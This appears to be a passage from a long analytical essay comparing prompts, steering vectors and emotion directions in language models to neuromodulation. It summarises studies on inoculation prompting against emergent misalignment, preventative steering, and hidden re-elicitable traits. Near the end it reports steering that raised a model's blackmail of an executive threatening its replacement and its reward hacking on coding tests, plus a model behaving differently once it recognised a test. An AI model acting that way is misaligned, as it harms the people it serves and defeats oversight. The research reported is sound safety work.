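If the instruction makes a model check more closely, knowing that the instruction is present doesn't help anyone guess the answer to an unseen question. But if it biases the model toward "no", they could guess "no" and be right three times in four. The same two-word instruction would modulate the first model and partly drive the second, and only an experiment can show which has happened.

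There is some evidence that prompts about manner change a network's internal processing as well as its wording. In *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, researchers prompted a model with different personas and located the activation direction for traits such as assertiveness under each one. The direction for the same trait changed with the persona, and these differences corresponded to differences in behaviour when the researchers used the directions for steering. A prompt that only added stock phrases to the output would probably not do this.

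The effect of an emotional framing also depends on the model. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compares replies to patients with a brain aneurysm who were anxious either about treatment or about the aneurysm bursting. Gemini 3 Pro opened with empathy in 40 percent of replies when the patient feared treatment and 85 percent when the patient feared bursting. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate fell from 48 percent to 28. Dopamine can likewise have opposite effects on cells with different receptors. However, the two framings differ in subject as well as emotion, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of emotion.

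### The anxiety questionnaire

The best-known experiment on emotional prompts seems at first to show a model with a mood. Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, gave GPT-4 a standard questionnaire for people about how anxious they feel at the moment. It has 20 items, such as "I am tense", each rated from 1 to 4, so totals run from 20 to 80. The team put different texts of about 300 words before the items:

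| Text before each item | Average total |
|---|---|
| None | 30.8 |
| A traumatic story | 67.8 |
| A traumatic story, then a relaxation exercise | 44.4 |

In people, a score up to 37 means little or no anxiety, and 45 or more means high anxiety. The five stories produced average scores from 61.6, for a road accident, to 77.2, for a military scene. The relaxation exercises varied more in their effect, and the most effective was one that GPT-4 wrote for chatbots. Neutral text raised the scores less than any story did and lowered them less than any exercise did.

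GPT-4 may only have been continuing the tone of the text. The stories were in the first person, and the instructions asked it to answer according to its "current state". After a vivid account of an ambush, "very much so" is a likely reply to "I am tense", whether or not anything else about the model has changed. Ben-Zion and colleagues use "state anxiety" as a metaphor, and Ben-Zion said in Marketplace's *AI chatbots mimic human anxiety, study finds* (2025) that models mirror human patterns because they are trained on human text.

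The design also limits what the scores can show about duration. The researchers sent each of the 20 items separately, preceded by the whole story. Nothing carried over between items, so a high total reflects 20 separate readings of the story.

A better test is whether an emotional text affects a task unrelated to feelings. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked models to imagine a scene that would make them happy, sad, angry or anxious, without naming the emotion. They put the scene into the conversation as though the model had said it about itself. The models mostly rated the emotion in the expected range, then played the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a draw but lose money in the long run, and the other two pay $50 a draw and make money in the long run.

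On average, the emotions did not significantly change how the models played. In some combinations of model and agent design, anger made the models less sensitive to penalties or quicker to settle on a few decks. The models in the game had only about 4 to 20 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently. Ho and colleagues also cite earlier work by Coda-Forno and colleagues in which anxious prompts increased exploration in a simpler gambling task.

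A text can greatly change how a model describes its feelings while barely affecting its decisions. The questionnaire scores alone are closer to the ferry prompt than to modulation, because the story largely supplies the answers. The effects of anger on penalties are better evidence of modulation, since the story contains nothing about which deck to choose, but they are weaker and less consistent.

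### Notes that a model writes for itself

A developer's system prompt, like a fixed temperature, does not meet the state-dependence criterion. An instruction such as "Be cautious" stays the same whether the model's last ten answers were right or wrong.

Text that the model writes itself comes closer to qualifying. A coding assistant might fail three times and write "Earlier fixes broke other tests, so run the full set each time" in a memory file. When it rereads the file in a new conversation the next day, the note makes it more careful. If the program that saves and reloads the file counts as part of the system, then the system has set this signal from its own recent history. Written reasoning works in a similar way over a shorter period, since a model that writes "I'm not sure about this step" will attend to those words as it continues.

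Ordinary replies can have this effect without anyone intending it. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a conceptual paper, argues that a model's earlier inferences stay in the context and increasingly shape how it interprets new messages. *Agent Drift* (2026) gives the example of one unnecessarily long reply that sets a precedent for more. This feedback is the opposite of the loop in which hunger leads to eating and eating ends hunger, because nothing returns the length to a set point. If each reply were 10 percent longer than the last, the tenth reply after a 200-word one would be about 520 words long.

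The case for notes as a state signal rests more on the logic of the loop than on direct measurements. A tester could measure the notes' effect with the earlier fixed-request test, changing only the note between runs. The tester would again have to separate manner from fact. "Run the full set of tests" affects how the assistant works on any problem, while "The bug is on line 40" is just content stored in a memory file.

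### An instruction that changes what training leaves behind

In ordinary use, a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. Whether in-context learning counts as learning depends on how you define learning. But during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), a prompt can have a lasting and rather surprising effect.

In *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems with answers written in Spanish, in capital letters. The model picked up both habits and showed them on unrelated questions. The team then repeated the training with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" in every example. When tested without the prompt, the model almost never used Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. When the training prompt was instead "You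 always capitalize your responses", the model kept the Spanish and lost the capitals.

In another experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Ordinary training produced a model that answered in Spanish about 60 percent of the time and in French about 40 percent. When the prompt about Spanish accompanied the Spanish answers during training, the finished model reliably answered in French.

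The method also works on more serious side effects. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code often become hostile or deceptive on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Training with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the system prompt greatly reduced this behavior once the prompt was removed, and the model still learned to write insecure code. A similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the flaw in the code didn't have this effect.

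The usual explanation is that the prompt makes the trait less surprising. In the soup example, the gradient for the chosen word was one minus its probability. Suppose the first word of a Spanish answer has a probability of 0.01 without the prompt and 0.95 with it. The prompt then reduces the word's gradient from 0.99 to 0.05, so training on that word should do little to make the model more likely to use Spanish in general. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) calls this "explaining away" because the prompt already accounts for the trait.

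One important similarity to neuromodulatory control over learning is that a signal present during the experience determines which parts of it have a lasting effect, even though the training answers are identical in both runs. Dopamine has a similar effect when it arrives after one action and not another.

The resemblance is limited, however, because the prompt, like any other, affects learning only through the gradient, so it fails the strict test of the fifth criterion. It also works by driving the trait. *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method in four other settings. The more strongly a prompt produced the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it tended to protect against it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The prompts that influence learning most are therefore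 often those that do worst on modulation. Wording also matters, since changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made one prompt much less effective.

The training may also hide a trait instead of preventing the model from learning it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with thousands of harmless examples. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler in 31 percent of replies. Models trained with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never did so when tested without a system prompt, excluding one failed training run. Restoring the training prompt raised the figure to nearly 100 percent. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also raised it substantially, though the increase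 varied widely between training runs.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) links the return of a trait to how closely the model's internal activity under a new prompt resembles its activity under the training prompt. In the three-factor rule, a synapse doesn't change without the modulator. In inoculation prompting, the weights do change, but much of what they store is tied to the training prompt. The closest biological parallel is probably state-dependent memory, in which an animal trained under a drug remembers better when given the drug again.

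### How prompts score

For a developer's prompt, the boundary here includes the network and its context. For a note the model writes for itself, the boundary also includes the program that saves and reloads the note.

| Criterion | Prompt that states a fact | Prompt that sets a manner | Self-written note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Yes, if short | Yes, if a few numbers describe its effects | Yes, on the same condition |
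| Duration | Yes, by renewal | Yes, but obedience fades in some models | Yes, and a saved note can outlast the conversation |
| Modulation | No | Yes, where it does not dictate the answer | Only if it sets a manner |
| State dependence | No | No | Yes |
| Influence on learning | No weight changes in use, indirect in training | No weight changes in use, indirect in training | No weight changes in use, indirect if included in training |

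A short prompt that sets a manner can therefore pass the core of the core-and-grades rule, although temperature could not. If the prompt doesn't depend on the model's state, it modulates the model as a sedative modulates a patient. A note such as "Check every step" would get a higher grade if the model wrote it after its own failures, because the note would then depend on the model's state. A tester has to examine each prompt separately, because changing a few words can turn a modulator into a driver.

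## Do directions added from outside qualify?

A prompt affects a model through the input tokens. In steering, a researcher changes the residual stream directly while the text stays the same, much as an experimenter can inject a drug into an animal's brain without showing the animal anything new.

### Making a vector and adding it

To make a steering vector for caution, a researcher collects two sets of texts that differ mainly in how cautious they are. The model reads both sets, and a program records the residual stream at a chosen layer. The researcher averages the recordings for each set and subtracts one average from the other:

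$$v = \bar h_{\text{cautious}} - \bar h_{\text{incautious}}$$

Averaging removes much of what varies from text to text, such as the subject, so the difference should mostly reflect caution. When the model runs on new text, the program replaces the stream's vector $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ at chosen layers and positions. $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value steers the model away from caution.

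Earlier methods searched for each steering vector by gradient descent. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, showed that subtracting one prompt's activations from another's could be enough. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", and adding the result made a model continue "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. With a wedding vector added at the best layer, the share of completions by OpenAI's GPT-2-XL that used wedding-related words rose from about 2 percent to over 90 percent.

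### Where the vector goes and how long it stays

A steering vector is low-dimensional by design, because one number sets its strength. Its reach depends on the layer where it is added. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33, which left 47 later layers the vector could affect. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), the best results for the same model came from changing layers 56 to 71, so the first change could affect only the last 24 layers. Testing either case would still require the random-vector control.

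How long the vector's effect lasts depends on how the program adds it. Many methods add the vector again at every token, so it persists in the same way as a temperature setting. Turner and colleagues added theirs at only some positions in the prompt. The altered keys and values from those positions stayed in the cache, where later tokens could attend to them after the program had stopped adding the vector. The transcript and the weights are not enough to reconstruct this trace. Measuring how long it lasts would require comparing runs on identical text, so the wedding-filled completions don't measure it.

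The effect can also end while the program is still adding the vector. McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B everyday questions while steering it towards unrelated subjects. In one case, the model answered a question about probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and began a much better answer. The model restarted in 7.4 percent of 4,877 steered responses, and the new attempt was better in about half of those. Four smaller models improved on a first attempt in fewer than 1 percent of responses. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses included a restart.

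The restart seems to depend mostly on the text, since an unsteered model given an off-topic beginning corrected itself more often than the steered model did. What happened after the restart is harder to explain by the text, because the steered model's own corrected text helped it stay on topic about twice as much as an equally long on-topic passage did. A tester therefore can't infer how long the signal's effect lasts from its strength, and has to measure both.

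### A side effect on everything else

Adding $\alpha v$ is an addition on its face, but it also produces a small change in gain, because each block reads a normalized copy of the stream. Suppose $h$ has length 1, and $\alpha v$ has length 0.5 and is at right angles to $h$. The new vector has length

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2} = \sqrt{1.25} \approx 1.12$$

Normalization divides by this larger length, so everything that was already in the stream reaches the next block at $1/\sqrt{1.25}$, or about 0.89, of its former size. The reduction is much smaller for a weak vector:

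| Length of $\alpha v$ compared with $h$ | Factor applied to everything else |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.71 |

This leaves out the subtraction of the mean and the learned scaling factors that some models use. Entropy neurons reduce a model's confidence through the same mechanism. Steering away from a direction can have the opposite effect. If $h$ has length 1 and a component of 0.6 along some direction, removing that component leaves a vector of length 0.8, which normalization then scales up by 25 percent.

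The side effect is a real gain change, but weak evidence that steering modulates. Any vector of the same length at right angles to $h$ would produce the same change, so it can't explain the difference between a caution vector and a wedding vector. Better evidence has to come from the model's answers.

### Steering as a change in starting odds

One account of those answers treats steering and prompting as two ways of doing the same thing. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that both shift a model's belief in a concept, such as a persona it might adopt. Examples in the prompt add evidence for the persona, while steering changes the odds before any evidence arrives. If $o$ is the odds that the model's answer fits the persona, then

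$$\log o = a\alpha + b + \gamma N^{1-\kappa}$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $b$ is the starting point without examples or steering, and $a$ is how strongly the vector acts. $\gamma$ describes how much the examples count, and $\kappa$ describes how quickly additional ones lose value.

Suppose $b$ is −4, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\kappa$ is 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 16 examples before it is as likely as not to answer in the persona, because the square root of 16 cancels the −4. A vector that contributes 2 reduces this to four examples. It adds the same 2 to the log-odds however many examples there are, but the change in probability varies a great deal:

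| Examples | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% |
| 16 | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 98% | 99.8% |

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas, including psychopathic and narcissistic ones. The model saw up to 128 examples of answers in the persona, then judged whether a new statement was something it would say. The equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's average behaviour at steering strengths they had left out when fitting it. The equation stops working for very large vectors, and in at least one other model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

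On this evidence, the vector adds a constant and does not change the model's sensitivity to examples, which looks like driving. But the result depends on what counts as content. The persona-matching answer was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half. Someone who knew only the vector's strength could predict that the answers would sound psychopathic, but not whether the next one would be "yes" or "no". The vector raised or lowered the odds of "yes" depending on the statement. A persona vector can therefore pass the content test if the content is the answer to a particular question, and fail it if the content is the persona.

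Turner and colleagues' wedding vector more clearly fails to qualify because it supplied the subject, leading the model to talk about weddings whatever the prompt was about.

### Does steering change decisions or only words?

A fear vector might make a model write anxiously without changing its choices. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested this with decisions that emotions are known to affect in people. In one task, the model chose between a sure payment and a gamble whose average payout was within 15 percent of that amount. The team induced emotions either by prompting the model to pretend to feel them or by adding an emotion vector to its activations. Most of the detailed results come from Qwen3-4B, a small model that can write out its reasoning before it answers.

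With this reasoning switched on and no emotion induced, Qwen3-4B nearly always chose the option with the higher average payout. A prompt to feel fear made it refuse almost every gamble, however good. The fear vector also made it more cautious, but the model still gambled more often as the payout improved. The prompt led the model to write about how a frightened person would choose, while the vector made its reasoning sound frightened, with phrases such as "I'm shaking".

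Tak and colleagues described the choices with a curve that separates gain from addition:

$$P(\text{gamble}) = \sigma(\tau\,\Delta + c)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts log-odds into a probability, $\Delta$ is the gamble's average payout minus the sure payment, $\tau$ is the model's sensitivity to that difference, and $c$ is a general leaning towards or away from gambling. These invented figures show why a tester needs both good and bad gambles to tell a change in $\tau$ from a change in $c$:

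| | Gamble worth $4 more | Gamble worth $4 less |
|---|---|---|
| No fear ($\tau = 0.5$, $c = 0$) | 88% | 12% |
| Lower sensitivity ($\tau = 0.25$, $c = 0$) | 73% | 27% |
| General reluctance ($\tau = 0.5$, $c = -1$) | 73% | 5% |

Emotional prompts greatly reduced sensitivity to the payout, while emotion vectors mostly preserved it. In a second task, with equal chances of winning and losing, the fear vector raised the winnings Qwen3-4B required to accept even a small possible loss. This is closer to general reluctance than to a change in sensitivity. In some of the other models, the fear vector also increased the weight given to losses, which is a change in sensitivity.

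Steering can therefore change decisions as well as wording, but not dependably. The vectors had smaller and less consistent effects than the prompts, and neither method reliably changed how much the model relied on stereotypes when judging accusations. When the models answered without reasoning first, many of their choices barely responded to the payout, and Tak and colleagues call steering in this mode "largely cosmetic" for many tasks. If a model is insensitive to the payout, testing emotional steering on it can't show much about how the model weighs risks.

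### Letting the model's activity set the strength

Steering with a fixed strength $\alpha$ fails the state-dependence criterion, as a fixed temperature does. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) criticizes standard methods for treating every input alike, and several recent methods adjust the timing or strength of steering based on the model's own activations.

The simplest of them use a threshold. Let $p$ be the stream's component along $v$, which has length 1 here. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) sets out three rules side by side. The last two columns apply them with an addition of 2 and a threshold of 3:

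| Rule | New component | If $p$ was 1 | If $p$ was 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | $p + s$ | 3 | 7 |
| Cap | $\min(p, \tau)$ | 1 | 3 |
| Floor | $\max(p, \tau)$ | 3 | 5 |

*The Assistant Axis* set a minimum for a model's activation along a direction that separates its usual assistant persona from other characters. This floor was the 25th percentile of the values recorded across many roles and questions. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, it cut harmful replies to role-playing prompts by nearly 60 percent without reducing performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But the floor has no memory, and the component it corrects depends mostly on the user's latest message. The mechanism is therefore state-dependent only in the weakest sense, in which the signal follows the current input.

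Other methods steer activations toward a set point. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) treats ordinary steering as a proportional controller, which corrects in proportion to the remaining error, and notes that such controllers leave some error uncorrected. It adds terms to the controller to reduce that error. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, object that this method computes its control signals in advance, which makes it more like a timed series of doses than true feedback. Their controller measures the gap between the current activation and the set point at each layer and scales the added vector to match.

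Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, added a memory of recent tokens. Their controller keeps the strength fixed but varies the probability of steering each token:

$$p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar e_t$$

The error $e_t$ is how far the direction's current level falls below the set point, and $\bar e_t$ is a running average of recent errors. The program keeps $p_t$ between 0 and 1, then uses a random draw to decide whether to steer. Suppose $p_0$ is 0.2, $\kappa_p$ is 0.1, $\kappa_i$ is 0.3, and the current error is 1. If the level has only just fallen below the set point and the average error is 0.1, the probability of steering is 0.33. If it has been below for a long time and the average error is 1, the probability is 0.6. The same current activation can therefore lead to different steering depending on its history, as the fourth criterion requires.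 In tests on two models, this controller changed behaviour most when it could steer only a small share of the tokens.

If the system includes both the network and its controller, this setup meets the state-dependence criterion. But its feedback loop is narrower than the one linking thirst, dopamine and drinking, because the controller corrects only the level of the direction it adds. A closer counterpart would strengthen a caution vector because the model's code kept failing its tests, and weaken it once the code worked.

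### Adding a trait so that the weights don't learn it

Steering a finished model doesn't change its weights, but adding a vector during fine-tuning can change what the model learns. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced this method, called preventative steering, in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They made a vector for an unwanted trait by prompting a model to show the trait or its opposite, averaging its activations over each set of replies, and subtracting the second average from the first. They then added the vector while fine-tuning the model on data that would normally teach it the trait, and removed it afterwards. The finished model showed less of the trait than it did when fine-tuned on the same data without the vector.

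Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, repeated the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with replies that expressed an "evil" persona. Another model scored how evil the trained model's answers were, from 0 to 100. After training on moderately evil replies, the average score was 34.3 without the vector and 1.3 with it. After training on the most evil replies, it was 91.7 without the vector and 33.3 with it. A random vector of the same length gave almost no protection.

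The protection has a cost. When Grant and colleagues put all the evil replies in capital letters, ordinary training produced a model that wrote 99.4 percent in capitals. With the vector, the figure was 50.8 percent, so the model also learned less of a harmless habit. The cost to factual learning was smaller in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), in which Chen and Andy Arditi taught the same model 1,000 new facts. Ordinary fine-tuning also made the model more likely to invent information. They compared two ways of using a hallucination vector to bring this back down to its original level:

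| Method | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without steering | 93% |
| Adding the vector during fine-tuning | 79% |
| Subtracting the vector when people use the model | 37% |

Adding the vector during training also preserved scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found that other behavior can change while these scores stay stable. In three models trained on hallucinated answers, steering changed MMLU scores by at most 2.1 points. On one safety test, however, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 61 to 22 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 72.3 to 4.4 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. Hallucination itself fell much less. Training on the hallucinated answers had weakened the models' refusals, so the vector may mainly have prevented that weakening. With a vector for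 sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), slightly more harmful requests succeeded on the same test in Llama. Each result comes from a single training run.

### Why supplying a trait can prevent learning it

The proposed explanation, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) summarizes it, is that the vector relieves the weights of the need to shift in that direction. A calculation with one number shows the idea. Let $w$ be the amount of the trait that the weights produce, let the vector supply a further amount $\alpha$, and suppose the training data call for a total of 1. If the weights change in proportion to the remaining error, then

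$$\Delta w = \eta\,(1 - w - \alpha)$$

Starting from $w = 0$, training without the vector pushes the trait up. If $\alpha$ is 1, the error is zero, so training does not push the trait either way. If $\alpha$ is 2, the vector supplies too much of the trait and training pushes it down.

Grant and colleagues found this reversal in their model. They measured how closely the push from training aligned with the evil direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. The alignment averaged 0.0122 without the vector and −0.0214 with it. Both values are small, but the sign matters. When the researchers trained for one round without steering and forced the part of the gradient along the evil direction to point away from the trait, the trait score fell from 90.0 to 0.5. Forcing it towards the trait gave a score of 97.7, even on normal data. The reversal also explains why preventative steering can remove a trait that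 a model already has. In a model that had already learned the evil persona, further training on evil data left the score 61 points lower with the vector than without it.

The explanation is incomplete. Removing the push along the evil direction should have prevented most of the learning, but with that push removed and no steering, the model still reached a score of 89.6. At the strength used in the main experiments, the vector also increased the prediction error on the training text about as much as a random vector did, whereas an inoculation prompt makes the text easier to predict. The one-number calculation allows for this increase, because supplying too much of a trait also leaves an error, in the opposite direction.

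In the three-factor rule, a neuromodulator can also reverse the direction of learning, by multiplying an existing eligibility trace. A steering vector instead changes the activity itself. Like a prompt, it affects learning only through the gradient, so it fails the strict test of influence on learning. Grant and colleagues manipulated the gradient directly, which is closer to a third factor, but this isn't steering, and forcing the gradient towards the trait made the model's replies much less coherent.

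A better biological parallel is an experiment in which a rat that already knows one cue predicts food learns little about a second cue presented with it. Dopamine signals the prediction error in that experiment. The vector corresponds to the first cue rather than to dopamine, because it accounts for the outcome and leaves less error to learn from.

The result also depends on which model receives the vector. Adding a vector to the model being trained can keep a trait out of its weights, but adding one to the model that writes the training data can put a trait into the trained model's weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes steering one model and training a second, unsteered model on its output. The second model's activations shifted towards the steering vector within 1,000 training steps, even when the vector was random.

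### A verdict for each criterion

The boundary here includes the network and the code that adds the vector. For influence on learning, it also includes the training process.

| Criterion | Fixed strength | Strength set by a controller |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Yes, if it enters early enough and does more than a random vector | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Duration | Yes, by repeated addition or through altered keys and values | Yes, while the controller keeps steering |
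| Modulation | No for a topic, partly for an emotion or persona | The same |
| State dependence | No | Yes, most clearly when the controller remembers recent tokens |
| Influence on learning | None in use, indirect in fine-tuning | None in use |

An emotion or persona vector can pass the core of the core-and-grades rule if the question still determines the answer, as it did when Qwen3-4B evaluated gambles with the fear vector added. At a fixed strength, such a vector modulates the model as a drug would. It gets a higher grade if a controller with a memory controls its strength. A wedding vector fails the core regardless of who or what controls it, because it supplies the subject of the text.

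## Do directions the model activates by itself qualify?

In steering, outside code controls when a signal arrives and how strong it is. Some directions also become active during a model's ordinary processing, without outside code, so they could meet the state-dependence criterion even if the boundary is drawn around the network alone. The most detailed study of such directions is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers looked for directions that represent emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tested whether they affect its behaviour. They stress that the results don't show that the model feels anything.

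### Finding 171 emotion directions

The team started with 171 emotion words, such as "calm", "desperate" and "proud". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics. Each story was about a character with that emotion, and Claude was told never to use the word or a direct synonym. The model then read the stories, and the team averaged its residual stream from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. An emotion's vector is the average for its stories minus the average across all the emotions. The team also removed the directions that varied most in emotionally neutral dialogues, since these probably reflect something other than emotion. Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

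The directions respond to the meaning of a text as well as its wording. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking a painkiller. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams made the "terrified" direction more active in later layers, although the user expressed no fear.

Sofroniew and colleagues then looked for the main ways in which the 171 vectors differ. The largest accounted for 26 percent of the variation and had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. The second accounted for 15 percent and had a correlation of 0.66 with ratings of arousal, or how intense an emotion is. These correlations cover only the 45 emotions with human ratings. The team treats them mainly as a sanity check, because simpler representations of words have a similar structure.

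### Effects on preferences and misconduct

To test whether the directions affect choices, the team had the model choose between every pair of 64 activities and used the choices to give each activity an Elo score, as in chess ratings. Activities tended to score higher when the "blissful" direction was more active as the model read about them (a correlation of 0.71), and lower when the "hostile" direction was more active (−0.74).

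The team then steered the model with 35 of the vectors while it read about half the activities. On average, "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard chess scale, an activity that the model had chosen over a rival half the time would now win about 77 percent of the time with "blissful" and 15 percent with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors, steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how well the direction's natural activity had predicted preferences. This makes it more likely that the natural activity also affects choices, though the added vectors were half as long as the average residual stream vector, which is a large disturbance.

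Much smaller additions, a twentieth of that average length, changed how often the model misbehaved. In one test, an AI assistant was about to be replaced and had found compromising information about the executive in charge. In another, the model had to write code to pass tests that no honest solution could satisfy. It could admit this or resort to reward hacking, which here means passing the tests without doing what the task intended. The table shows how often the model chose blackmail in the first test and reward hacking on one of the coding tasks:

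| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail results come from an earlier version of the model, because the released version often recognized the scenario as a test and so didn't blackmail anyone. Across seven coding tasks, reward hacking rose from about 5 percent with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70 percent with equally strong steering towards it.

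Other emotions had less predictable effects. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so valence alone cannot explain the results. Steering towards anger increased blackmail at low strength, but at high strength the model tended to reveal the secret to the whole company, so it could no longer use the secret for blackmail.

### Can recall replace a lasting level?

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion directions mostly track whichever emotion is relevant at the current position, whereas a person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. When a text returned to someone it had mentioned earlier, the direction for that person's emotion became active again in the later layers.

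Some of this activity carries over into neutral text. In one pair of prompts, a user described a marriage as going either well or badly, then used identical words about an anniversary party. In the later layers, activation along the "happy" direction differed between the two versions throughout the identical words, though only slightly by the end. It differed strongly again just before the model's reply. The signal therefore outlasts the processing of a single token, but an effect across one short message is much briefer than a mood.

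The team also searched for a direction that stays active whether or not the emotion is relevant. They generated dialogues that each began with a description of a character's emotional state, then trained a classifier to identify the emotion from the model's activations while that character spoke. With 15 emotions to choose from, guessing would be right about 7 percent of the time. The classifier did much better on dialogues it had not seen:

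| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion | 71% |
| Hides the emotion | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story | 76% |
| Discusses other people | 83% |

The neutral topic is the closest of these to a mood, and it had the lowest accuracy. The classifier also failed to generalize to ordinary documents, where the passages that activated its directions most had little discernible emotional content and the activations were very weak. The team concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. If the model keeps a lasting emotional state, they think it may be nonlinear or stored in the keys and values of earlier tokens, where attention can retrieve it.

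They contrast this with brains, which maintain states through recurrent activity and neuromodulation, and suggest that persistence may be the wrong thing to expect from a transformer. Whether recall can do the same job depends on what triggers it. Let $u_j$ be the emotional impact of an event at position $j$. A lasting level that fades with time and a signal recalled through attention are then

$$m_t^{\text{level}} = \sum_{j \le t} \lambda^{t-j} u_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad m_t^{\text{recall}} = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj}\, u_j$$

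Here $\lambda$ is the fraction of the level that remains after each token, and $\alpha_{tj}$ is the attention weight from position $t$ to position $j$. If attention fell by the same fraction with every token of distance, the two signals would be the same apart from a constant factor. This is possible in a transformer, but attention, unlike a fading level, also depends on the current query.

For example, suppose a test failed ten tokens ago, with an impact of 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, the level is now 0.35, whatever the model is writing. An attention head might put a weight of 0.5 on the failure while the model writes more code, but only 0.01 while it writes a birthday poem. For the code, recalling the failure through attention would work as well as keeping a level, but only the level would noticeably affect the poem. Moods and arousal also affect unrelated activities, so a claim that a model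 has anything like them requires a test on an unrelated task.

*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) describes a system with an explicit level, an agent's emotional state, which a program stored and updated at every turn. The agent recovered after hostile input and showed hysteresis, meaning that its state depended on its history as well as its current input. A version that recomputed the emotion separately at each turn showed neither recovery nor hysteresis. But that version had no memory, so the comparison doesn't show what a transformer could achieve by attending to earlier turns.

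### Present in many layers, but how many parts respond?

The 171 vectors had much the same arrangement from the early-middle layers to the late ones. This is weak evidence that they influence many parts of the model, because additions to the residual stream persist by default. A signal can be available to every later attention head and feed-forward block even if only a few respond to it.

Influence on many kinds of behaviour isn't enough either. Temperature affects every task while acting on a single readout, so the emotion vectors' effects on preferences, coding, blackmail and sycophancy don't show that the vectors act on many parts of the model. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* locates neurons and attention heads across the layers of LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct that produce emotional expression. Adjusting them together made the model express the intended one of six emotions more than 99 percent of the time.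 The study identifies many sources of emotional expression, but measuring the signal's reach requires counting the components it affects.

A more serious problem is that each position may have its own signal. On eight prompts where a suitable reply would differ in emotional tone from the user's message, the directions' activity at the end of the message correlated at only 0.11 with their activity just before the reply. If that is typical, the emotion directions fail on reach for the same reason glutamate does. But the prompts were chosen to produce such differences, so they can't show how much of the activity positions share in ordinary conversations.

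### Supplying words or changing choices

Multiplying an emotion vector by the unembedding matrix shows which words the vector directly promotes. The "desperate" vector raises the logits of "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the "sad" vector raises those of "grief", "tears" and "lonely". To this extent, the vectors act as drivers, because they promote emotional words whatever the text is about.

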